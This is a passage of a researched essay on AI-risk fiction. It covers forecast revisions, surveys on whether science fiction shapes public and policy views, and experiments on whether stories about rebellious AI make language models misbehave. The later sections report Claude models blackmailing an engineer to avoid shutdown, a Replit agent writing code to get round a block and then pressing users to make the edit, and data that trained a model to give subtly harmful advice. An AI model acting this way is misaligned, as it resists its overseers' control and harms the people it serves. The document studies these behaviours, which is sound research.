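Unlike Sable's story, parts of *AI 2027* are easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. The scenario predicted that AIs would score 85 per cent on a standard programming test by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5 per cent. It also predicted that OpenBrain's revenue would reach $18 billion a year, slightly less than the roughly $20 billion that OpenAI reached. These results show that the scenario is at least partly falsifiable. But they all concern the years before the AI becomes more capable than the scenario's writers, and a correct forecast of revenue gives little reason to trust a forecast of what Agent-4 would want.

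AI 2027's authors kept their date estimates in separate documents, such as the *Timelines Forecast*, and have revised them repeatedly. The story was harder to revise. Lifland told AXRP that moving its events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes, even though Kokotajlo had moved his own median (the date by which he gave success a 50% chance) later before publication. Readers then associated the forecast with the year in the title. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later.

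Their estimates first moved later, then earlier. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI went from 2028 to about 2030. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly again in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. The research organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4 per cent under even their most aggressive model. All six authors now expect that an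 AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

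## Do these stories change what the public and governments think?

Yudkowsky and Soares included Sable's story in their book because they thought stories could persuade people in ways that dry argument can't. Researchers have tested whether stories about machines persuade people, but most asked about household robots, weapons or AI in general. Hardly any asked about a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal.

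### Pictures, reminders and a whole film

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter wanted to know whether science fiction turns Americans against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to frighten people. Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and tested whether the name "killer robots" changed people's opinions. They also asked which science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered this question before the questions about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards.

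Carpenter and Young reported on the political science site Good Authority that neither the name nor the reminder made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more opposed still if the questions about films came first. They called the effect among these fans strong but didn't give its size in their summary.

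Young and Carpenter controlled the order of the questions, so the reminder probably did make fans more opposed. But they couldn't control who was a fan, so the gap between fans and everyone else could have many causes. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical reasons, such as not wanting a machine to decide whom to kill. Carpenter had concluded from earlier polling that the weapons themselves scare people, not the name "killer robots."

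*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested how pictures and text affect support for AI. In March 2020, the researchers gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. Some people also saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film. Others saw Alexa and Siri, a pair of friendly robots, or no picture. People also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither. They then said how far they supported developing AI, funding it with public money and banning it. The researchers turned their answers into a score from 0 to 4, with 4 the most favourable to AI.

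The pictures had no significant effect on their own and accounted for only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in scores. The sentences had a slightly larger effect. People who read the hopeful one averaged 2.59, those who read neither averaged 2.50, and those who read the frightening one averaged 2.41. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was statistically significant.

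Skynet and Ultron did seem to matter when they appeared with the frightening sentence. People who saw that combination averaged 2.22, compared with 2.70 for people who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence. That difference of about half a point is noticeable on this scale, but it is between the highest and lowest of sixteen groups, so most differences were smaller.

The pictures may have had little effect because almost everyone had seen something like them before. Bingaman and colleagues could test the effect of seeing one more Terminator, but they couldn't find a comparison group of Americans who had grown up without seeing any. Their result is good evidence that a single frightening picture doesn't change many minds, but much weaker evidence about the effect of forty years of films.

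Appel, Krause and colleagues used a stronger treatment in *Meaning Through Fiction*. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. In *Robot & Frank* (2012), an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with the robot that looks after him. The other film, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), has no robots and is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Afterwards, and again about two weeks later, both groups answered questions about robots that care for elderly people, on scales from 1 to 5.

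Students who had watched *Robot & Frank* scored a point higher on having a clear idea of what such robots could do, and two weeks later the gap was still 0.97 points. This effect is large, but perhaps unsurprising, since they had just spent an hour and a half watching a robot look after an old man. Their willingness to use a robot was only 0.16 points higher, which could easily have been chance. With so few students, the true effect might have been anything from a third of a point lower to two-thirds of a point higher.

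Appel and colleagues emphasised an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that robots fitted into their lives, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. But the random assignment shows only that the film gave students a clearer idea of the robots. Those who felt that robots fitted into their lives might have been willing to use one even without that feeling.

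The film therefore gave students a mental picture of a robot without measurably changing whether they wanted one. It was a gentle film about a helpful machine, and Appel and colleagues warned that a story about dangerous human overconfidence might have had a more negative effect. None of these experiments showed participants all of *The Terminator*.

There is better evidence that people pick up information from fiction. Appel and colleagues describe experiments in which readers used information from a story, some of it false, to answer quiz questions about the real world. Rapp and colleagues found that readers did this less when the story had a fantastic setting. The first finding supports Yudkowsky's complaint about fictional evidence, but the second suggests that people partly discount far-fetched stories. If so, a realistic scenario like *AI 2027*, with its committees and revenue figures,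 might influence its readers' beliefs more than a film about a robot from the future.

Fiction can also change opinions in ways that critics don't expect. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories didn't reduce people's trust in politics, although many had assumed they would. These findings are a reason not to treat the weak results for robots as proof that stories have no effect, and to measure which responses to a threat people consider justified as well as how likely they think the threat is.

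### What science fiction viewers think

Surveys can cover years of viewing, which experiments can't. In their March 2020 survey, the researchers who tested the pictures of Skynet also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, reported that about 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. Of the 1,936 people, 35 named the Terminator or Skynet and ten named HAL or *2001*. Many more mentioned robots (554) or computers (245). Only 56 mentioned AI taking over or ending the world.

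People whose first thought was of science fiction were no more opposed to AI than anyone else, and neither were people who watched a lot of it. When the researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later, how much science fiction someone watched didn't predict how their support for AI had changed.

Viewing did predict differences in scores when combined with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the predicted score was 2.89 for keen science fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. But among keen viewers, those who often talked about technology scored 1.77, compared with 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggested that the news, which was mostly positive, made friendly machines seem more plausible, whereas people's conversations focused on the frightening ones. That could be right, but all the combinations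 together explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in scores, and small effects that point in opposite directions may not recur in another sample.

In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were keener on developing the more speculative technologies of uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. They were keener on uploading even though the television series *Black Mirror* has shown people imprisoning and torturing uploaded minds.

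Heavy viewers of science fiction are more hostile than average to autonomous weapons, more favourable to mind uploading, and about average on AI. This pattern is hard to explain if science fiction simply makes people afraid of machines. Viewers may learn different lessons about different technologies, or viewing may not cause these attitudes.

A childhood love of gadgets could lead someone both to watch *Star Trek* and to support mind uploading. Researchers can adjust for age, sex and education, but much less easily for a love of gadgets. Interviewing people twice helps, because someone's opinion in September can't have caused their viewing in March. Something else could still have caused both the viewing and the later change of opinion. Only random assignment would rule that out, and researchers can't randomly assign people to twenty years of science fiction.

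### Asking people what influenced them

Several researchers have asked people whether science fiction has influenced them, and most people say yes. *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) found that 113 of 121 respondents said it had influenced their views of AI at least slightly. But the researchers recruited respondents on Reddit forums about science fiction and AI, and then among their own contacts, and 41 of them had doctorates.

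For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues surveyed a much better sample, with about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States. They asked whether portrayals of AI weapons in popular culture had influenced people's thinking about regulating real ones. In India 57 per cent said yes, as did 51 per cent in the United States and 39 per cent in France. In Japan 51 per cent were unsure.

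When the survey asked people to explain how, 76 per cent in Japan, 58 per cent in France, 50 per cent in India and 42 per cent in the United States said they didn't know. Many others said that AI needed regulating without mentioning popular culture. Bode and colleagues said they couldn't judge how far fiction had affected opinions about regulation, and that they hadn't designed the survey to show causes.

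Bode and colleagues also asked which kind of story had influenced people most. Among the stories, people in all four countries most often chose the one in which AI produces smarter weapons that can attack or protect the people who made them. The story of a machine uprising came second everywhere except Japan, where it had little influence. People answering in their own words often worried about malicious humans and unreliable machines. The researchers concluded that the Terminator image might be less influential than many assume.

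Their description of the uprising story is the closest these studies come to a question about misaligned superintelligence. But it describes a "malevolent super-intelligence" that overthrows its creators, while Bostrom's argument doesn't require malice. Someone who feared an indifferent machine with the wrong goal would have had no story that matched that fear. None of these researchers asked whether people expected to win a war against a superintelligence, or whether anyone would be left to rebuild.

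Researchers could also start with those questions to test whether the difficulty of depicting superior minds has affected the public. They could show one group a film in which people narrowly defeat a machine, and another group a version in which everyone dies before noticing that anything is wrong. Both groups could then estimate humanity's chances in a real conflict. If their answers were the same, the convention that people can beat the machine would seem much less important.

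### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, separated what people can imagine from what they expect. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and half in 2024 and 2025. None of the students studied science or engineering. They asked the students to describe a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the students thought would really happen.

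Students easily imagined bad futures, such as wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third of them used a film as shorthand, as in "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better healthcare or robots that washed the dishes, and several students described little more than a smart home. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and blame it on a shortage of stories about good futures.

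Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Only eight said it hadn't influenced them, and seven of those eight had mentioned it anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

But very few of the students believed the films. Two thought science fiction was highly realistic, six thought it was completely unrealistic, and most of the others saw some truth in it, heavily exaggerated. The students tended to put the worst futures 100 or 200 years away. A few had become more optimistic about AI because they found the films so negative. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film, which is what Piper feared.

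These interviews are good evidence that stories supply images and plots, even to people who have never seen them, but weaker evidence that a shortage of cheerful films causes the gap. Some students pointed out that a story needs conflict, and a future in which everyone is content may be hard to describe for the same reason it is hard to film. Sixty students in one city also don't represent the public, and the interviews included no comparison group from a country without Hollywood films.

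The gap also differs from Vinge's difficulty. The students struggled to describe a happy society, which requires no superhuman intelligence. They had no trouble describing a superior enemy, because films had already simplified that kind of enemy for them.

### An hour of argument

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

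*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

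The median rose more, from 50 to 70 per cent, but it could have jumped those 20 points because a few people moved up one range. The survey offered seven ranges instead of letting people write a number, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so the 40–60 range counted as 50 and the next one up as 70.

How much people changed their estimates depended on what they already knew. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered one, for an average increase of 12 points. Those who had heard a great deal changed their estimates by an average of 3 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised one, though two people are too few to show a trend.

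The survey had no control group, so nobody knows how much people's answers would have changed without the talk. They had just spent an hour with a man who co-wrote the paper and thinks superintelligence will kill everyone, and some may have felt they ought to agree. People who choose to spend an evening on this subject also aren't typical. The second survey came immediately after the talk, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

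Still, this is the only study here in which participants were asked directly about AI ending or permanently disempowering humanity. It suggests that newcomers will change their minds when they hear an argument, whatever they had absorbed from films.

Before the talk, the newcomers' estimates weren't clearly different from those of people who knew the subject well. An estimate of around 50 per cent from someone who has barely heard the arguments is an alignment intuition in the strict sense. It might come from films, the news, trusted friends or the title of the book, but the survey didn't include a question about its source. For comparison, the median answer to a similar question among 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 was 5 per cent, although that question didn't include the assumption that companies would go unimpeded.

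### Films or events?

Many people outside that lecture hall were also worried. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, in which 70 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When students put the same statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40 per cent agreed. The statement is about priorities, so someone could agree with it while thinking extinction very unlikely. Films seem unlikely to explain the difference between the voters and the undergraduates, who had presumably grown up with many of the same ones.

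Timing is a better guide to what changed people's minds, and it suggests that developments in AI mattered more than films. *The Terminator* was more than 35 years old when only 56 of 1,936 Americans said that AI made them think of a takeover or the end of the world. After ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent that December to 52 per cent the following summer, according to the Pew Research Center. Pew did not ask about human survival, but no film released in those months could plausibly have caused such a rise. Meanwhile, people were using the new chatbots and hearing the heads of AI companies warn of extinction.

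By 2026 people could also draw on their daily use of AI and on news of real incidents, such as the OpenAI models that got past their controls that July. Vicsek and Pinter saw the beginning of this change in Budapest. Students in the later interviews relied less on science fiction and more on their own experience of ChatGPT, and they talked more about jobs and misinformation. That experience made the films seem silly to some students, but others thought the films might have been partly right, since a chatbot could already talk so fluently.

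In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that people compare AI to films because history offers so few examples of a new technology threatening everyone. He mentioned the rapper Snoop Dogg, who made sense of Hinton's warnings by asking whether we were in a movie.

Events therefore explain the rise in concern better than films do, but films may help explain what people picture when they worry. Someone who had never seen a killer robot on screen could still be alarmed by Hinton's warnings, but might imagine something other than a war.

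### WarGames, Mission: Impossible and the asteroids

Few people have checked the common claim that a film changed government policy. Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* notes that scholars rarely use observational data to study the connection between popular culture and global policy. To collect such data, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their events. The evidence about American presidents consists mostly of anecdotes, some much better than others.

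The best example is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager dials into a military computer, thinking he has found some new games, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on the weekend it came out. A few days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and said, "the problem is much worse than you think."

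The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) traced the memos and studies that followed Reagan's question. Fifteen months later, they led the president to sign a classified directive on computer security, NSDD-145. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington.

It is a good example because each step has a date and leads to the next. The film prompted a question, which prompted an inquiry, which led to a directive on the same subject. But some specialists already knew of the danger. According to FindLaw, a few scientists had worried about such break-ins since the early days of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and American intelligence was already exploiting similar holes in Russia and China. The screenwriters had checked their plot with one of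 these scientists, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Through the film, his warning reached a president who might not have read his papers. Without the film, a directive might still have come, but probably later.

Reagan's question and the directive were also about people breaking into computers. *WarGames* shows another danger that is much closer to misalignment, a military computer that can't tell a game from a real war. Vessey could find out within a week whether an outsider could get into the Pentagon's computers, but he couldn't have found out what a superintelligence would do.

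The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is weaker. In October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI that required companies to tell the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

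Reed's remark suggests Biden was already worried. Reed also said Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had learned how AI can clone a person's voice. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023, and on 21 July the White House said it was already developing an executive order. Much of the final order dealt with matters unrelated to the film's plot, such as discrimination by landlords and visas for skilled workers. The film may have made Biden more eager to sign the order, but no sentence in the order is known to have come from the film.

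Ord believed that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped to win support for planetary defence against asteroids. The dates make some influence possible. *Deep Impact* opened on 8 May 1998, and later that month NASA told Congress that it would try to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. *Armageddon* didn't open until July, so it can't have influenced that decision, although it might have helped to keep the public interested afterwards.

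But a committee of scientists had already proposed NASA's search in 1992, at the request of Congress, two years before the comet that Ord mentioned hit Jupiter. The films may have made it easier to fund an existing plan, but nobody has shown that they did. An older work of science fiction had a clearer influence. The scientists called their plan the Spaceguard Survey, after a project in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973). In the novel, people set up the project only after an asteroid destroys part of Italy.

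## Do stories about rebellious AI make AI systems misbehave?

Researchers can't control how much science fiction people grow up with, but they can choose the text a language model learns from. They can train two versions of a model on nearly the same documents, leave discussion of AI out of one version's training text, and compare their behavior.

### How a model learns what an AI does

Companies train chatbots in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The text includes recipes, court judgments and film scripts, so the model picks up how cooks, judges and film characters tend to talk and behave. In post-training, the company turns this predictor into an assistant. It shows the model examples of good answers, rewards the kinds it wants, and sets problems in mathematics and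 programming whose solutions a computer can check. Some companies add a midtraining stage in between, which uses a smaller amount of carefully chosen text.

If a pretrained model is asked to continue a passage in which an engineer reaches for the off switch and the computer begins to speak, a model trained on a lot of thrillers will probably make the computer object. That is harmless in a story, but a chatbot also has to produce the words of an AI, and the same thrillers may influence what it produces. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that text about misbehaving AI in the training data makes the trained AI more likely to misbehave. The researcher Alex Turner described this concern in an essay in March 2025.

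A related theory, the persona selection model, describes how this might happen. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises it, a model learns many characters during pretraining, and post-training brings out one of them and refines it as the assistant. On this view, the model retains the rebellious computer among its other characters, and an unfamiliar situation might bring it out even if the model doesn't believe the stories or resent anyone.

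### Four models with different reading

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They trained language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), tiny by current standards.

The researchers trained four models. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove documents that discussed AI or mentioned other intelligent non-humans unfavourably. This removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining text, which they replaced by repeating some of the rest. The other two models got the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, which imitated research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film summaries. One model's invented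 documents showed AIs doing the wrong thing when they faced important decisions, while the other's showed them doing the right thing, often after considering the alternative.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. The misaligned answer was always one that would help an AI pursue almost any goal, such as by avoiding a shutdown or gaining resources, as instrumental convergence predicts. One question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, put the model in charge of designing its successor. The model could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

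Articles and podcasts about AI safety supplied 2,671 of the questions, and the invented documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the models had learned anything more general. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. For the last column, the researchers gave the models the same post-training and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

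| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Talk of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Misalignment documents added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Alignment documents added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

In the bottom row, documents about well-behaved AIs cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, and they worked just as well on textbook questions that none of the documents covered. Training a model on documents about AI can clearly change how it behaves when someone tells it that it is an AI.

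The evidence that bad examples do harm is much less consistent. Adding misalignment documents raised the figure by only six points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on the most documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the model trained on ordinary data, with 21 per cent against 34 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, as other researchers have found with toxic text.

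Timing seems to matter as well. Adding a small number of misalignment documents near the end of training did more harm than spreading about ten times as many through all of training. Misaligned choices on the article questions rose to 67 per cent when the researchers added the documents only during midtraining, and to 74 per cent when they added them at the very end of pretraining. After post-training, both models still chose the misaligned answer about 42 or 43 per cent of the time.

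The drop from 45 to 31 per cent, which came from removing talk of AI, is the result closest to the popular worry about films, but it should be read with some caution. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model was close to chance. It also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the ordinary model's weakness at multiple choice. The researchers also trained each version only once, because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much identical runs would differ by chance.

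A larger problem for judging the effect of stories is that the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI. It removed stories about HAL, but also news reports, research papers and Bostrom's arguments about instrumental convergence, so nobody can tell from the result how much of the 14-point improvement came from removing the fiction.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers added only stories about good AIs, including out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include them. Huckleberry Finn, for example, got a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories worked far less well than the invented documents. The researchers suggest this may be because fiction spends most of its words on scenery, plot and other people. If so, novels about wicked machines may also be an inefficient way to teach models bad behavior. But the invented documents also resembled the test much more closely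 than *Huckleberry Finn* does, and the models may have been too small to apply a lesson from a novel to being shut down.

### The blackmail test

Much larger models had already misbehaved in a way that resembled a film plot. Anthropic described a test in 2025 in which an AI controls the email of a fictional company with fictional staff. In one version, its instructions are to serve American interests. It finds messages showing that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and models from other companies sometimes threatened to expose people like Kyle unless they called off the shutdown.

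Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for this sort of behaviour. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by mistake, training for other skills might have spilled over, or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the test gave the model tools and let it act alone. Further post-training also made experimental models behave better, which it shouldn't have done if post-training was the cause.

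The researchers thought the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. To support this, they changed the AI's name in a similar test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more under randomly chosen names than when the AI was called Claude, though it misbehaved quite often as Claude too. The effect of the safety training apparently depended partly on the name. This suggests that the model had worse tendencies beneath that training, but it doesn't show where they came from.

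The researchers then tried to change what the model expected of AIs in general. They generated stories, none of them about blackmail, in which an AI followed Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. They trained a model on these stories after pretraining, then gave it some ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories.

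A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though the drop can't all be attributed to the stories. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories showed an AI handling an awkward conversation calmly, with a narrator describing its thoughts. The benefits of the constitution documents also persisted through later post-training.

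Stories helped Anthropic's models, although fiction about Huckleberry Finn's companion had done little for the models that Tice and colleagues trained. This may be because Anthropic's models were more capable, or because its stories explained why the AI behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the stories' emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

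The most efficient remedy was training on advice about ethical dilemmas, not stories. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the test, which lowered its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They then trained it on conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the improved examples.

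### From a technical post to a headline

The technical post mentions science fiction in one sentence, a cautious claim that science fiction was "most likely" where the model had picked up its idea of how AIs behave, since the machines in such fiction are often less aligned than Anthropic would like.

Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company added in the same post that post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

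The technical post explains where a model got its expectations, which are one part of an explanation that also includes a gap in safety training. The public statement attributes the blackmail itself to "internet text", a vaguer source that could include an essay by Yudkowsky as easily as a *Terminator* script.

Journalists mostly attributed Claude's blackmail attempts to fiction. In *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, Leistner (2026) reported for Euronews that the company thought it had found the reason in fictional stories online. Another article was headlined *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*. Such coverage presented a likely source of a model's expectations as the reason for the blackmail attempts.

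Some people went further and concluded that anyone who writes about dangerous AI is helping to create it. The explanation is convenient for an AI company because it traces a fault in the product to other people's writing. But even if the explanation is entirely right, the company, not the novelists, chose to train Claude on their novels and released the model.

### Does the remedy identify the cause?

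Stories about good AIs could improve a model's behaviour even if stories about bad ones had never harmed it, just as driving lessons would make a reckless teenager safer whether he learned his bad habits from car-chase films or from his father.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) achieved a similar improvement without stories in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two open models on documents that explained a set of principles and the reasons for them. The principles covered how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and borrowed some Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After further training on examples of good behaviour, misbehaviour in tests like the blackmail scenario fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other. Li and colleagues start from the idea that examples alone don't show which principle lies behind them. That could fully explain the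 misbehaviour, without any influence from stories about rebellious AI.

Anthropic's stories tested part of the hypothesis. They changed what the model had read about AIs before its chat training, and its behaviour changed too. If a model's general picture of AI had no influence on its behaviour, the stories should have had no effect. It is reasonable to infer that the picture the model had before the stories also influenced its behaviour. But that picture came from all of the pretraining data, and fiction about AI is only a small part of that data.

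The blackmail test also resembles a thriller. It gives the model a threat, a deadline and a guilty secret, and most readers would see at once that the secret could be used for blackmail. A model that continues the plot may be following the conventions of stories in general. Machines do blackmail people in science fiction, as the drone does in *The Player of Games*, but human characters were doing it long before there were computers. The model could be imitating a character like an employee desperate to keep his job.

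*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that stories about humans can make an AI system misbehave. Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, none containing an AI, in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper responds to an insult with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. The trained model gave such advice to 16 per cent of rude users and to none of the polite ones. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to 0.9 per cent of rude users.

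The model also picked up attitudes that no character stated. In another experiment, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narrator described body language that hinted they disliked the work. A model trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent after neutral stories and 66 per cent after stories whose helpers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

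The researchers also tested which characters influenced the model most by giving helpful and dismissive ones different harmless quirks, such as suddenly talking about bees or crows. The model adopted the helpful character's quirk in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 per cent. It learned more from characters who already resembled it. If that holds for fictional machines, HAL would be a worse influence than Skynet, because he is polite and useful before he starts killing people.

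These results make it more plausible that fiction can teach a model to misbehave, even fiction that isn't about AI. But they come from concentrated training on thousands of nearly identical stories, while an ordinary model's training data includes thrillers among billions of other documents.

### A drop in the ocean

Critics accused AI Futures Project of causing the misalignment it wrote about in *AI 2027*. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group replied that post-training matters far more than pretraining. It noted that Claude 4 mostly behaved like the assistant Anthropic had trained it to be, rather than like the Terminator, and even seemed to share the company's interest in animal welfare, which is uncommon both on the internet and among fictional robots.

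They expected post-training to matter even more in future, as companies trained models to succeed at long, difficult tasks, which might itself create misalignment. They described an AI agent, used by the programming company Replit, that kept trying to edit a file it had been told to leave alone. When Replit blocked it, the agent wrote a separate program to get round the block and then tried to persuade users to make the edit. A strong push towards finishing the job was enough to cause this behaviour, without a fictional villain to imitate.

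They also discussed the clearest experiment then available, in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on fake documents reporting that Claude constantly cheated on its tasks. It became more likely to cheat than a version trained on documents reporting the opposite, but even simple post-training aimed at behaviour removed most of the tendency.

They called anything they wrote, including their own scenario, "a drop in the ocean", because models already learn from thousands of stories about good AIs, thousands about bad ones, and millions about good and bad people. A rough calculation supports them. Tice and colleagues spread about 5.5 billion tokens of misalignment documents through training. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, so this was equivalent to about 40,000 novels. The documents raised misaligned choices by six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other.

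So no single author is to blame, but thousands of stories that make no difference individually might make one together, especially if they share the same conventions. A single work might also matter a little if it is about a particular named model. An expert told the AI Futures Project team that such text might matter more than text about AI in general, since a later model could identify with the named one. For example, future versions of Claude may well be trained on accounts of the time Claude blackmailed an engineer.

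The claim about post-training has held up less well. Claude Opus 4, the model best known for blackmail in the test, belonged to the same Claude 4 family that the team had offered as evidence of good behaviour. The good behaviour and the blackmail are compatible if the safety training covered little besides chats. A commenter on the team's post had similarly suggested that an AI far outside its post-training falls back on characters from pretraining. The commenter's examples were both human characters, Iago from *Othello* and Littlefinger from *Game of Thrones*, schemers who tell people what they want to hear.

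However, Tice and colleagues also ran the same questions on some ordinary open models. OLMo-2, which is about as big as their models, chose the misaligned answer only 8 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. That is slightly better than the model trained on extra text about good AIs. The models differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison, but the result suggests that a model can do well on this test without anyone having altered its training data in this way.

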